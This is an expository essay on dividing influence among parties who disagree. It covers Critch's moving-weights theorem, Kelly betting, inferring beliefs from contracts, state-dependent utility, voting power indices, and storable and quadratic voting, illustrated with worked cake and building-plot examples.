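| $x$ (risk-neutral) | 0 | €100 | €0 | €90 | 90% and 10% |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 0.5 | €98.80 | €1.20 | €82 | 90% and 10% |
| $\ln x$ | 1 | €90 | €10 | €72 | 90% and 10% |
| $-1/x$ | 2 | €75 | €25 | €62.50 | 90% and 10% |

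With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is $1/x$, so if the cake is red, the rule becomes $0.9/x_1 = 0.1/x_2$ and Alice gets nine times as much as Bob. With a risk aversion of 2, marginal utility is $1/x^2$, and Alice gets only three times as much because three squared is nine. Risk-neutral parties value every euro equally, so in each state the party that thought that state more likely gets the whole pot.

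The influence column doesn't change with risk aversion, because the formula for influence contains only starting weights and forecasts. The money a party keeps depends on both its forecast and its risk aversion, so knowing that Alice got €75 and Bob €25 isn't enough to tell how far apart their beliefs were. They would divide the pot that way if they had put red at 90% and 10% with a risk aversion of 2, at 75% and 25% with logarithmic utility, or at about 63% and 37% with square-root utility.

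Risk aversion also makes it harder to choose a plan first and divide the proceeds later. Pratt and Zeckhauser imagine three oil companies that could buy a drilling lease, and ask whether they must settle their shares before deciding to buy. If the companies agree on the odds, they can leave the shares until later as long as their utility functions have the same shape in a certain technical sense, for instance if all are logarithmic. If they disagree on the odds, they must meet a much narrower condition, constant absolute risk aversion, which means that each company's willingness to take a given gamble doesn't change as it gets richer.

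Suppose Alice and Bob both have utility $-e^{-x/20}$. The efficient rule gives the party that was right 20 × ln 9, or about €44, more than the other, whatever the size of the pot. They would split €100 into €72 and €28, and €200 into €122 and €78. They can therefore make their bet today and decide tomorrow which project to put the money into. Parties with logarithmic utility would give 90% of either pot to the party that was right, so the size of their bet depends on the project, and they have to consider the two together.

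In groups that don't meet these conditions, which venture the members prefer may depend on how the proceeds are divided. Pratt and Zeckhauser proved that such a group will sometimes accept a lottery between two ventures even though it would reject either one on its own. They call this a "Horror", but it is no stranger than the couple's coin toss between Paris and the Bahamas.

Under a linear contract, each member of a group gets a fixed sum plus a fixed fraction of the proceeds. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected Wilson's main result by showing that when members have different beliefs, linear contracts are sufficient for the group to work as a syndicate, but not always necessary. They are necessary if the group must work as a syndicate whatever its members believe.

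Pratt and Zeckhauser advise parties to specify their side bets before any results come in, provided that someone can enforce the bets. This advice applies to influence as much as to money. Once Ines and Karl know that the ground is firm, Karl has no reason to agree to pay her €6,000 or to accept a smaller weight.

### Kelly betting

In the table above, the logarithm is the one case in which the parties' shares of the money match their influence. Gamblers know a rule for sizing bets that leads to the same place. Suppose someone gives an event a probability $p$ and can bet on it at $b$ to 1, winning $b$ euros for each euro staked. If the odds are favourable, staking everything maximises the expected profit, but one loss is enough for ruin, and over many such bets ruin becomes almost certain. The Kelly rule, which takes its name from the engineer John Kelly, is to stake the fraction $f$ of one's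 wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth:

$$p\ln(1+bf)+(1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

At the best stake, a slightly larger bet would add as much to this sum through a possible win as it would subtract through a possible loss. That means $pb/(1+bf)=(1-p)/(1-f)$, which gives

$$f=\frac{bp-(1-p)}{b}$$

A ticket that pays €1 if the event happens has price $q=1/(1+b)$, and in terms of $q$ the same fraction is $(p-q)/(1-q)$. Someone who thinks the event's probability is below $q$ should bet against it, staking the fraction $(q-p)/q$.

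If Ines and Karl each have €50 and bet on the drilling test, the price must make her bet match his. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that this price is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. Here it is 55 cents. Ines stakes 56% of her money, or €27.78, on firm ground, and Karl stakes 45% of his, or €22.73, on wet ground. If the ground is firm, she ends up with €72.73 and he has €27.27. If it is wet, she has €22.22 and he has €77.78. Their shares of the money equal their influence after each result.

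Demski explains why by noting that a Kelly bettor gets the same result by betting against herself, spreading all her money over the two outcomes in proportion to her beliefs. Ines puts €40 on firm and €10 on wet, while Karl puts €15 on firm and €35 on wet, for a total of €55 on firm and €45 on wet. When the ground turns out firm, the partners divide the whole €100 in proportion to what they had put on firm. Ines takes 40/55 of it, or €72.73. Her €40 is her original €50 times the probability she gave to firm, so the division follows Bayes' rule, as influence does. A reader of Demski's post pointed out that Beygelzimer and colleagues had published the result for money nine years earlier.

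In one simulated market, 100 Kelly bettors started with equal wealth and random beliefs about how often an event occurs. After the event had occurred in 10 of 15 trials, the richest bettors were those who believed it happens about two thirds of the time. Although no bettor ever changed their beliefs, the market price closely followed the observed frequency because money moved to the more accurate bettors.

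A market price is also enough to reach an efficient division here. There are many efficient divisions, one for each set of starting weights, and *Problems in the Economic Theory of Insurance* explains that trade at equilibrium prices selects one. For Kelly bettors, this is the division where each person's starting weight equals their initial share of the money.

Many gamblers find Kelly stakes too large and bet a fixed fraction of them. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as making a full Kelly bet with a belief between one's own and the market's. At half stakes, Ines would bet as if she thought firm ground was 67.5% likely. Such caution can be sensible with money, but moving too little influence leads to the wrong decision. If the partners moved only a quarter of the Kelly amount, her influence would be about 0.56 after a firm result and 0.43 after a wet one. Both values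 lie between the tipping points, so the partners would put up the mixed building either way, which without side payments is the worse plan for both.

### Why would anyone bet influence this way?

Demski found the match between Critch's theorem and Kelly betting puzzling. In another post, *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, he had concluded that nearly all the usual arguments for the Kelly rule fail unless a person's utility is roughly logarithmic in money. For example, someone who cares only about expected money should bet everything every time, accepting near-certain ruin for a tiny chance of a fortune, so the common argument that repeated bets make it necessary to avoid ruin doesn't apply to them. Demski accepted one argument that doesn't depend on logarithmic utility, that no other strategy beats Kelly betting more than half the time, but this matters mainly to people who want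 to be richer than others.

Logarithmic utility is roughly plausible for money, but not in every case. An exception is a person who needs $5 for the bus, has $2.50, and has no other use for money that day. They should stake everything on a fair double-or-nothing bet, because it gives them a 50% chance of catching the bus. Under the Kelly rule, they would stake nothing, because the bet is only fair.

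The value of influence usually jumps at tipping points instead of rising steadily. Once the test result is in, Ines gets nothing from any influence below 0.4, 6 points from any between 0.4 and 0.6, and 10 from any above that. Moving from 0.59 to 0.61 is therefore worth 4 points to her, while the larger move from 0.45 to 0.55 is worth nothing. Demski expects a selfish party to ignore bets that can't carry it across a tipping point and to care a great deal about those that can.

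The example of the plot shows how far such a party might depart from the Kelly stake. Suppose each partner starts with a weight of 0.5 and can bet as much of it as they like at the market price of 55 cents for firm ground. With a full Kelly bet, Karl would stake about 0.23 on wet ground. If he could choose the stake alone, he would do better with only 0.09. If the ground is wet, he wins 0.11 and gets his workshop with a weight of 0.61. If it is firm, he still has 0.41, just enough for the mixed building. He would expect 8.8 from this bet, compared with 7 from the Kelly bet. Ines would refuse the other side, because a firm result would raise her weight only to 0.59, and she would expect 4.8 instead of the 6 she can have without betting. No single stake suits both partners, because Ines wants one large enough to take her past 0.6 and Karl wants one small enough to leave him above 0.4.

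Demski imagined agents that somehow settle on a Pareto optimal policy together, and argued that they exchange influence for the common good rather than betting for themselves. He found this very counterintuitive, since an altruist seems to have no reason to bet. He didn't conclude that altruists should make Kelly bets with money.

A commenter replied that ordinary selfish consent is enough, and that the puzzle comes from treating influence as money. Neither party has a selfish reason to object to a bet that each believes will make them better off. In the cake example, if the value of half a cake rises for both Alice and Bob, the bet on the colour stops being an improvement for them once that value reaches 27. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 begin to favour cutting the cake in half at the same value, so the moving weights lead to the bet exactly when both parties would selfishly choose it. The commenter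 added that many shifts in influence will not change what the group does, but are harmless. The theorem implies only that an efficient plan can be described in terms of moving weights, and other descriptions may fit it equally well. Demski agreed and wrote that he had been confused.

The commenter is right that the parties consent to a plan for the building, and neither Ines nor Karl chooses a stake. Someone else in the discussion asked whether mutually beneficial trades could support a direct argument, without going through Pareto optimality. They can in the case of the plot. Suppose the plan is initially the mixed building either way, and Ines and Karl add a clause that gives Ines a 10% chance of the guesthouse if the ground is firm and Karl a 10% chance of the workshop if it is wet. Both benefit from this trade, and they can repeat it, with both benefiting each time, until the two chances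 reach 100%. Over all the steps, Ines gains 0.8 × 0.4 and loses 0.2 × 0.6, which leaves her 0.2 ahead, while Karl gains 0.7 × 0.4 and loses 0.3 × 0.6, which leaves him 0.1 ahead. They have then reached the guesthouse-or-workshop rule without either needing an opinion about the value of influence.

Karl's smaller bet looked attractive only because he was choosing it alone at a fixed price. The bet amounts to a plan to build the mixed building if the ground is firm and the workshop if it is wet. That plan is also Pareto optimal, but it is better for Karl and worse for Ines than the other plan, so it corresponds to a different starting weight. Neither theorem determines which of the two plans to choose, so Karl and Ines would have to settle that by ordinary bargaining.

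The commenter's exact match, however, depends on the symmetry of the cake example. Suppose Ines and Karl both value the mixed building at 7.1. Equal starting weights still lead to the guesthouse-or-workshop rule, from which Ines expects 8 and Karl expects 7. Karl expects 7.1 from the mixed building, so out of self-interest he would reject this rule. Both would do better than 7.1 if they built the workshop on wet ground and, on firm ground, used a lottery with a 70% chance of the guesthouse and a 30% chance of the mixed building. Ines would then expect 7.3 and Karl 7.6. This plan is also efficient, but it corresponds to a starting weight of about 0.48 for Ines.

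So selfish consent can take the partners from a wasteful plan to an efficient one, but it doesn't commit them to starting weights chosen in advance. Demski's first answer is still useful if they have made that commitment. If Ines and Karl have promised to count each other's interests equally on these scales, they should adopt the guesthouse-or-workshop rule, and Karl really would be betting for the common good, because Ines gains 0.9 from the rule and he loses only 0.1.

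## What retained influence shows about the risk a party took

When the cake turns out green, Alice gets none of it but still has a weight of 0.1. This is retained influence, the influence a party still has after an outcome that it had thought less likely than the other parties did. The commenter who answered Demski's puzzle about betting influence took it to be a reminder of how bad a treatment the party was willing to risk in the unlikely case, and thought it proportional to how unlikely the party had considered that case. Retained influence is not a direct benefit like the money left after a lost bet, which the loser can spend.

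Any weight below 1/3 gives Alice nothing from a green cake, so a weight of 0.1 is worth no more to her than zero when the cake is the only decision. It would help her only if it could change another decision. Suppose a jar of cherries comes with the cake, worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob on top of whatever else they get. After a green cake, giving the jar to Alice scores 0.1 × 10 = 1 and giving it to Bob scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the robot gives it to her. With a weight of zero, she would not get the jar either.

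### The terms Alice accepted

With weights of 0.1 for Alice and 0.9 for Bob, the robot will take up to nine points from Alice to give Bob one more. If the cake is green, it takes only two for each point Bob gains, since Alice loses 20 points and Bob gains 10 when he gets the whole cake instead of half. Her retained influence therefore corresponds to the worst terms she accepted, which were much worse than the terms she got.

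The actual terms reach the limit when half a cake is worth 27 points to each party. At that value, both the parties and the robot would switch from the bet to an even split. Under the bet, if the cake is not red, Alice gives up 27 points so that Bob can gain 3, or nine points for each point he gains. She would risk this because if the cake is red, she gains 3 points and Bob loses 27. By her own odds, her expected gain is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and her expected loss is 0.1 × 27 = 2.7, so she breaks even.

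In this example, the commenter is right that the leftover weight measures the risk. It does so less directly when the parties' positions are not symmetric. When Ines and Karl both valued the mixed building at 7.1, equal starting weights led to a rule that Karl would have refused out of self-interest. Unless he willingly accepted those starting weights, his weight after the ground proves firm does not show what he was willing to risk.

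The word "proportional" also needs a correction, because retained influence depends on the other party's forecast as well. The table assumes equal starting weights.

| Alice's probability of green | Bob's probability of green | Alice's influence after green | Alice's influence after red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% | 17% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 10% | 52% |

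Alice holds the same opinion in the first three rows, but the influence she keeps ranges from 10% to 50%. In the last row she thinks green is ten times less likely than in the first, yet she still keeps 10% because Bob also thinks green is unlikely. Her influence after green is proportional to the probability she gave it only before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

### Working back to the beliefs

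The first and last rows of the table differ in the weight Alice would have had after a red cake. Someone who knows the starting weights and the weights after each colour can therefore work out what both parties believed. Critch calculates the weights from the beliefs, and with two possible observations that calculation can be reversed with a little algebra.

Divide Alice's weight by Bob's after a red cake, then divide the result by the ratio of their starting weights. Call this $L$. It equals Alice's probability of red divided by Bob's. The same calculation for a green cake gives $M$, the ratio of their probabilities of green. If Bob's probability of red is $q$, Alice's is $Lq$, and since each person's two probabilities add up to 1,

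$$1-Lq=M(1-q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{1-M}{L-M}$$

With equal starting weights and later weights of 0.9 and 0.1, $L$ is 9 and $M$ is 1/9. The formula gives (8/9)/(80/9) = 0.1 for Bob, and Alice's value is nine times that, or 0.9. For Ines and Karl, $L$ is 8/3 and $M$ is 2/7, so the formula gives 0.3 for Karl and 0.8 for Ines.

In practice an observer would need to see the contract, because only one of the two outcomes will happen and the weights for the other appear only there. The starting weights matter as much as the later ones. If Alice had started with 2/3 of the influence and still moved to 0.9 after red or 0.1 otherwise, the formula would put her probability of red at about 96% and Bob's at about 21%.

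When the parties nearly agree, small changes in the weights also have a large effect on the estimates. Suppose they start equal and Alice's weight becomes 0.52 after red and 0.48 after green. Then Alice put red at 52% and Bob put it at 48%. If her weight after red were 0.53, the estimates would be 42% and 38%, so a change of one percentage point in a weight moves each estimate by about ten. If the weights don't change at all, both ratios are 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so we can tell that the parties agreed on the odds but not what those odds were.

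The method fails when there are three possible outcomes. Suppose the drilling test can come back firm, damp or wet, and the ratio of Ines's weight to Karl's is multiplied by 2, 1 or 1/2 respectively. Karl might have given the three results 10%, 70% and 20%, and Ines 20%, 70% and 10%, so that both thought the ground was probably damp. But the same ratios would result if Karl had given them 30%, 10% and 60%, and Ines 60%, 10% and 30%, so that both thought damp ground unlikely. Karl's three probabilities are unknown, and there are only two equations for finding them, one for each person's probabilities adding up to 1.

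### When only the decision is visible

Most contracts would not mention weights. Alice and Bob's might read "red to Alice, green to Bob", which would result from any weight for Alice above 2/3 after red and below 1/3 after green. If they started with equal weights, Alice's and Bob's forecasts for red could have been 99% and 1%, 70% and 30%, or 60% and 10%. The contract shows for certain only that Alice thought red more likely than not and Bob thought it less likely than not.

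Knowing that Alice and Bob signed willingly narrows down what they could have believed. If each could have insisted on splitting the cake, which is worth 20 for certain, Alice must have expected at least 20 from the bet, so she gave red a probability of at least 2/3. By the same reasoning, Bob gave it at most 1/3. This rules out the pair of 60% for Alice and 10% for Bob, since Alice would then expect only 18. Knowing that someone agreed to a plan can therefore reveal more about their beliefs than the plan alone, though a wide range of beliefs remains possible.

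A guaranteed minimum causes a different error. Suppose the contract sets the weights as usual, except that nobody's influence may fall below 0.2. Alice and Bob still hold forecasts of 90% and 10% for red, but Alice's weight is now 0.8 after red and 0.2 after green, and Bob's weights are the reverse. The formula therefore gives their forecasts as 80% and 20%. If Alice had been certain of red, she would still keep 0.2 after green, even though she had thought she was risking nothing. That influence would come from the guaranteed minimum, so it wouldn't show how much she had doubted red.

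### Unlikely, or merely unimportant?

Someone who knows all the weights can still be misled if they don't know what the parties care about. Suppose instead that Alice thinks red and green are equally likely. A red cake is strawberry, which she loves, and a green one is pistachio, which she barely values. A whole red cake is worth 54 to her and half of one 36, while a whole green cake is worth 6 and half of one 4. She expects 0.5 × 54 = 27 from the bet and 0.5 × 36 + 0.5 × 4 = 20 from the even split.

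These are the first Alice's numbers, and the two would also agree on every other plan for the cake. An observer who assumed that cake is worth the same to her in either colour would describe both with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, then conclude that both were 90% sure of red. The mistake is to infer beliefs from weights alone. Critch's theorem starts from known beliefs and utilities, and it allows a party to care more about one state of the world than another. On the second Alice's own scale, her weight after green would be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.36, and the low value she puts on pistachio would account for the difference between that and 0.1.

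Economists call this state-dependent utility, because how much a person values something depends on which state of the world comes about. As Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, explains, it is a problem for anyone who tries to infer beliefs from bets. The trouble is that choices depend only on probability multiplied by utility. If $\pi(s)$ is someone's probability for state $s$ and $u_s$ is their utility there, then for any positive numbers $a(s)$ the pair

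$$\sigma(s)=\frac{\pi(s)\,a(s)}{\sum_t \pi(t)\,a(t)},\qquad w_s=\frac{u_s}{a(s)}$$

leads to exactly the same choices. With $a$ equal to 1.8 for red and 0.2 for green, the second Alice's probabilities change from 50% and 50% to 90% and 10%, and a whole cake becomes worth 30 in either colour. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accordingly represent such preferences with probabilities that are not unique, and have to give a separate economic reason for picking one set of them.

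The standard example comes from *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann 1987), in which a Mr. Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. Baccelli makes Mr. Smith a surgeon, so that his opinion of her chances is worth having, and considers several ways her death might change him.

Suppose he thinks success and failure equally likely, but would enjoy everything half as much without her. He would then make the same bets, at any stakes, as a man who puts success at 2/3 and cares equally about money either way. If her death would devastate him so much that money meant nothing to him, he would bet as though it were impossible. In a similar case from Baccelli, a political expert expects a candidate to win and regards this as such a disaster that no payoff would matter to her afterwards. If she had been a party to an agreement about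 influence, she might have given up all of her influence in the outcome she thought most likely.

Other reactions can be detected from bets. Suppose Mr. Smith thinks his wife's operation has a 50% chance of success, and that he would become cautious if she died, so that $x$ dollars would be worth only $\sqrt{x}$ to him, while they are worth $x$ if she lives. He can choose a ticket that pays $100 if the operation fails, or one that pays $100 if it succeeds and a one-in-five draw also comes up. He takes the second, which is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, while the first is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. He therefore appears to think that failure has less than a 10% chance. If the prize is $9, the first ticket is worth 1.5 and the second 0.9, so he takes the first. An observer who saw his bets at several stakes would notice this inconsistency and know not to infer his beliefs from any single bet.

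Savage handled such cases by describing the consequences more fully. Mr. Smith's winning $50 while his wife is alive and his winning $50 after she has died would count as different consequences. Baccelli objects that Savage's method would then require preferences over impossible options, such as one that guarantees $50 and a successful operation even if the operation fails. The fuller descriptions would also rule out, by definition, utility that depends on the state.

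The economist Jacques Drèze, who made the correspondence public, developed another approach, for people who can affect the event in question. His example is an archer who stands to win $100 for missing the target. The archer might miss on purpose, so he will accept the bet more readily than his opinion of his own skill would justify. Drèze built this power to change the odds into the theory, aiming to solve both problems together. Baccelli replies that Mr. Smith has no power over his wife's operation. Ines and Karl likewise cannot make the ground firmer.

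Baccelli prefers a method based on a theorem by Karni and Schmeidler, which adds questions about imaginary situations with stated odds. For the cake, one could ask Alice to suppose that a fair coin will decide the colour, and whether she would rather have the whole cake if it is green or a one-in-nine chance of the whole cake if it is red. The Alice who doesn't care about colour would choose the green cake. The one who loves strawberry would be indifferent, because a ninth of 54 is 6. The question fixes the odds, so her own forecast doesn't affect her answer, and the questioner can then work out her real forecast from her other choices.

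Nobody can toss a coin to decide whether the ground under a building plot is wet or whether Mrs. Smith lives, as they could with a cake. Baccelli concedes that the meaning of such imaginary preferences is open to doubt, and argues that any complete solution has to go beyond observed choices. Such preferences also can't completely identify the beliefs of the devastated Mr. Smith, though they can show that he is indifferent to money after his wife's death rather than certain that she will live. A contract over influence therefore requires asking the parties what they care about as well as what they expect, and relying on honest answers.

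### Moral theories that buy influence where the stakes are high

A proposal about moral uncertainty, where someone is unsure which moral theory is right, shows how far influence can shift between parties whose beliefs don't differ. It treats the theories as negotiators who reach an agreement before they know what kind of person they will guide or what kind of world that person will live in. A theory that puts Britain first would most want influence over a British person if that person became a member of parliament.

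One such trade is between a theory on which what matters is that you don't lie or steal and a theory on which what matters is total welfare. A clerk's conduct matters as much as a president's on the first theory, but far less on the second. If people's effects on the world follow a log-normal distribution, in which a few people have enormous effects, the least influential 75% of people might account for 75% of what matters on the first theory and only about 38% of what matters on the second. The first theory could then guide those 75% and the second could guide everyone else. Each would get more than half of what matters by its own standard. The second would have no influence over a typical person, even though the trade was made knowing that most people are typical.

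The same reasoning applies to the size of the universe. Suppose both theories think a large world and a small one are equally likely. The welfare theory has 18 points at stake in the large world and 2 in the small one, because nine times as many people live in the large one. The other theory has 10 at stake in each. If they start with equal weights and someone rescales both to run from 0 to 10 in each world, the welfare theory has 64% of the influence in the large world and 17% in the small one. The formula for recovering beliefs then gives $L$ = 1.8 and $M$ = 0.2, which would mean the welfare theory put the chance of a large world at 90%, when it actually put it at 50%.

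The proposal concludes that people in a finite world should reduce their credence in theories that add up welfare, or give those theories less influence. Only the reduction in influence follows from the trade, because a finite universe is no evidence against a moral theory that never predicted an infinite one. The difference between credence and influence is greatest for a theory on which infinitely more is at stake in an infinite universe, since it might trade away all its influence over finite worlds for a small chance of controlling an infinite one. It could then have no influence in a finite universe, even if it had assigned a 99% probability to the universe being finite.

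## Whether influence can be divided

A weight can be any number from 0 to 1, but Ines and Karl have only three buildings to choose from, and the best one changes only when the weight crosses a tipping point. If Ines bargains her share of the influence up from 50% to 55%, she may gain nothing, because the same building may still be best. How finely people can share influence depends on the decision they face and the options they have.

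### Shares of votes and shares of control

Dividing votes may not divide power in the same proportion, although votes look easier to share because people can count them and hand them out in any proportion. Suppose three shareholders hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51. It passes if all three support it, if only the first and second do, or if only the first and third do. The first shareholder is decisive in all three cases, because the motion would fail without those 50 votes. The second is decisive only when the third is opposed, and the third only when the second is opposed. The shareholders are therefore decisive in 3, 1 and 1 cases, so 49 votes give no more power than one.

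A party's Penrose-Banzhaf index is the number of winning combinations that would lose without it, divided by the sum of these counts for all parties. Here that gives 60%, 20% and 20%. The Shapley-Shubik index is based on every order in which the parties could join the motion one at a time. A party's index is the share of orders in which its votes first bring the total up to the required number. The shareholder with 50 votes does this in four of the six orders and the others in one each, so the index is 67%, 17% and 17%. The two indices differ on how powerful the largest shareholder is, but both rank the other two equally.

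Luxembourg was once in an even worse position. From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy each had 4 votes in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A qualified majority took 12 of the 17 votes. As *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015) points out, every other country had an even number of votes. The others' votes for a proposal therefore came either to at least 12, enough to pass it without Luxembourg, or to at most 10, too few even with Luxembourg's vote. *Voting in the European Union* counts 14 winning combinations out of 64, and Luxembourg was decisive in none of them. It had 6% of the votes but scored zero on both indices. According to *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025), Brams and Affuso were probably the first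 academics to demonstrate this, and only in 1976.

Small changes to the rules would have given Luxembourg some power. If 11 votes had been enough, Luxembourg would have been decisive in six combinations, as many as Belgium, which had two votes. If a seventh country had joined with one vote and the threshold had stayed at 12, Luxembourg would have gained power even though its share of the votes fell. It and the newcomer together could have raised 10 votes to 12.

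A drafter could also start from the shares of power that the parties want and look for votes that produce them. *On the inverse power index problem* (2012) gives exact algorithms for this, but few divisions of power are possible when there are few parties. Whatever votes three parties hold, they can divide Penrose-Banzhaf power in only four ways: everything to one party, half each to two of them, 60-20-20, or a third each. Two parties can only share it equally or leave it all to one of them, so no voting rule of this kind can give Ines 60% and Karl 40%.

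Both indices count all combinations or all orders equally, so they miss alliances and habits of voting together. They also measure only control, so Luxembourg may still have had some influence if the other ministers cared about its interests.

### Compromises, lotteries and turns

The simplest way to give both partners something is to find an option between their favourites. Suppose Ines and Karl both value a compromise at $x$, on scales from 0 to 10. It is the best choice whenever Ines's weight lies between $1-x/10$ and $x/10$. For the mixed building, which both value at 6, this range is 0.4 to 0.6. A better design, worth 8 to each of them, would widen it to 0.2 to 0.8, while a design worth less than 5 to each would never be best. A good compromise therefore makes influence matter less, but this is a small loss because the partners have less to disagree about.

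More options allow a finer division. If the architect also offers a large guesthouse with a small workshop, worth 8.5 to Ines and 3 to Karl, this option becomes the best choice when her weight is between about 0.55 and 0.67. If the partners could put the dividing wall anywhere, and each extra metre was worth less to them than the last, nearly any change in their weights would move the wall. Alice and Bob's pot of money worked the same way. But some decisions, such as whether to build a bridge, have no useful middle option.

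A lottery can produce any division of chances, but it is wasteful when a decent compromise exists. If Alice and Bob toss a coin for the whole cake, each expects 15, while cutting it in half gives each 20. Or suppose Ines has 60% of the influence, Karl has 40%, and they draw lots in those proportions to decide who chooses the building. She expects 6 points and he expects 4. The mixed building would give them 6 each, so the lottery leaves Karl 2 points worse off and Ines no better off.

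If the guesthouse and the workshop were the only options, a lottery would make more sense. The only tipping point would be at 0.5, and a partner with a weight of 0.51 would get everything. At exactly 0.5 the two buildings would tie. Weights can't settle the odds of a lottery between tied options, so the partners would have to bargain over those odds separately and write them into the contract. Because they disagree about the ground, both partners expect more from letting the drilling test decide than from a fair coin toss, which is worth 5 to each of them.

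When decisions recur, the partners can take turns instead, provided each trusts the other to honour the next turn. This avoids the risk of losing everything on one toss, but it ignores how much each of them cares about a given decision. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) describes two people who face a series of yes-or-no decisions. Each person is equally likely to be for or against, and equally likely to care with strength 1 or strength 2. Suppose a win is worth as many points as the strength of the winner's preference, and a loss is worth nothing. If the two take turns, each wins every decision on their own turn and, because they agree half the time, half of the decisions on the other person's turn. Each therefore wins 75% of decisions and averages 1.125 points per decision. Voting and tossing a coin after every tie gives the same average.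 If the person who cared more always won, the average would be 1.19. This improvement is modest, but it would be larger if strengths varied more.

Taking turns works better when people use their turns to pick objects. Jackson and Sonnenschein cite a 1992 result by McAfee that, under some symmetry assumptions, when a group divides a set of objects by taking turns picking, the outcome approaches full efficiency as the number of objects grows. Each person picks what they want most first, so the order of the picks partly reflects how strongly they want each object.

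### Dividing by issue

Partners can get much of the same benefit by assigning each issue to whoever cares about it more. Suppose the plot has a garden and a cellar, and Ines and Karl must settle who gets each, whatever they build. The garden is worth 6 to Ines and 2 to Karl, and the cellar is worth 2 to Ines and 6 to Karl. If she takes the garden and he takes the cellar, each gets 6, compared with an expected 4 each if they toss a coin for the garden and another for the cellar.

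A weighted sum leads to the same division. When an issue is worth $a$ to Ines and $b$ to Karl, it should go to her if $w\,a$ is greater than $(1-w)\,b$, where $w$ is her weight. The tipping point is therefore

$$w^*=\frac{b}{a+b}$$

This is 0.25 for the garden and 0.75 for the cellar. At any weight in between, each partner gets one of them.

The formula also implies that influence can be divided finely when there are many small issues with tipping points spread evenly between 0 and 1. With twenty such issues, every five percentage points of influence would be worth about one issue, so Ines could point to a difference between a 55% share and a 50% share. The trade between moral theories divided influence this way, with one theory guiding most people and the other guiding the few with enormous effects.

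Dividing influence by issue can go wrong in several ways. Issues may interact, for instance if Ines plants the garden for quiet and Karl puts a noisy compressor in the cellar below it. An issue may come up that nobody thought to assign. The most serious problem is that only Ines knows how much she cares about the garden. If partners could win an issue just by saying it mattered enormously to them, both would say so about every issue.

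### Budgets of votes

A fixed budget of votes discourages exaggeration, because if Ines uses more of her votes on the garden, she has fewer for other decisions. In this respect votes are more like money than like influence, which people don't spend.

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed one such scheme with the European Union in mind. In *Storable votes* (Casella, 2005), each member of a committee that meets regularly receives one vote per meeting, to use then or save for later. Suppose there are two members and two meetings. A member who abstains at the first meeting has two votes at the second, when both members cast all their remaining votes. If strengths of preference are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the future counts as much as the present, a member should vote at the first meeting only when their preference is stronger than 0.5.

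Under ordinary voting, the two members toss a coin when they disagree, and they achieve 75% of the best possible gain over deciding at random. With storable votes they achieve 84%, according to Casella's formulas. She proved that with two voters, storable votes are better than ordinary votes whenever there is more than one meeting, and that their relative advantage grows with the number of meetings. The proof assumes that preferences are independent across people and meetings, and that a member is equally likely to favor either side of an issue.

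However, storable votes do slightly worse than ordinary ones with three or five voters, two meetings and the same even spread of strengths. This is partly because a member who saved a vote casts both at the last meeting, however little that issue matters, and may defeat a majority who care just as much. Casella's calculations suggest that the advantage usually returns with more meetings or less polarised preferences. People also seem able to use the scheme without solving the equations. *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) reports a laboratory test in which efficiency was very close to the theoretical prediction. Participants cast more votes when they cared more, although they didn't follow the exact strategies that the theory prescribes.

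Jackson and Sonnenschein go further and limit how often people may claim each strength of preference. In their example, weak preferences have strength 1 and strong ones have strength 2. With, say, 40 decisions, each person must mark exactly ten as "strongly for", ten as "weakly for", ten as "weakly against" and ten as "strongly against". Whoever runs the scheme then takes these answers as true and decides each issue for the side with the higher total. Lying about strength means swapping a strong claim with a weak one, which makes a person more likely to win what they care about less and lose what they care about more.

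Their theorem requires no monetary payments and covers any number of people and any target that is Pareto optimal before anyone knows their own preferences. As the number of linked decisions grows, there are equilibria in which people lie only as often as the budget forces them to, and every equilibrium gives each person nearly the target utility. A person who stays as truthful as possible is also sure of nearly that utility, whatever the others do. Jackson and Sonnenschein's 2007 paper contained an error in the definition of approximate truthfulness, but a *Comment* by Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) showed that the theorem holds once a bound in that definition is loosened.

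The assumptions are harder to satisfy in a partnership. The decisions must be independent copies of one problem, and whoever sets the budgets has to know how often each person will care strongly. Ines and Karl disagree about the ground and could easily disagree about this too. If Ines expects ten decisions that matter to her and Karl thinks there will be three, they have to bargain over the budget before they can use it to settle anything else.

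Quadratic voting doesn't require such a forecast of how often people will care. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, give everyone a stock of "voice credits" to spend over many decisions. Buying $v$ votes on a decision costs $v^2$ credits, so two votes cost four. Suppose winning rather than losing is worth $2u$ credits to a voter, who thinks each extra vote raises the chance of winning by $p$. The expected gain from $v$ votes, minus their cost, is $2puv - v^2$. This is largest when $v=pu$, so someone who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes. If everyone has the same $p$, the side that cares more in total wins.

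Lalley and Weyl prove that, under this assumption about $p$, only a quadratic price always has this effect. If the cost were $v^a$, votes would be proportional to $u^{1/(a-1)}$. At $a=1.1$, a person who cares twice as much as another would buy 1,024 times as many votes, and the most passionate voter would decide nearly everything. At $a=3$, the same person would buy only 1.4 times as many. As $a$ increases further, the system approaches one person, one vote.

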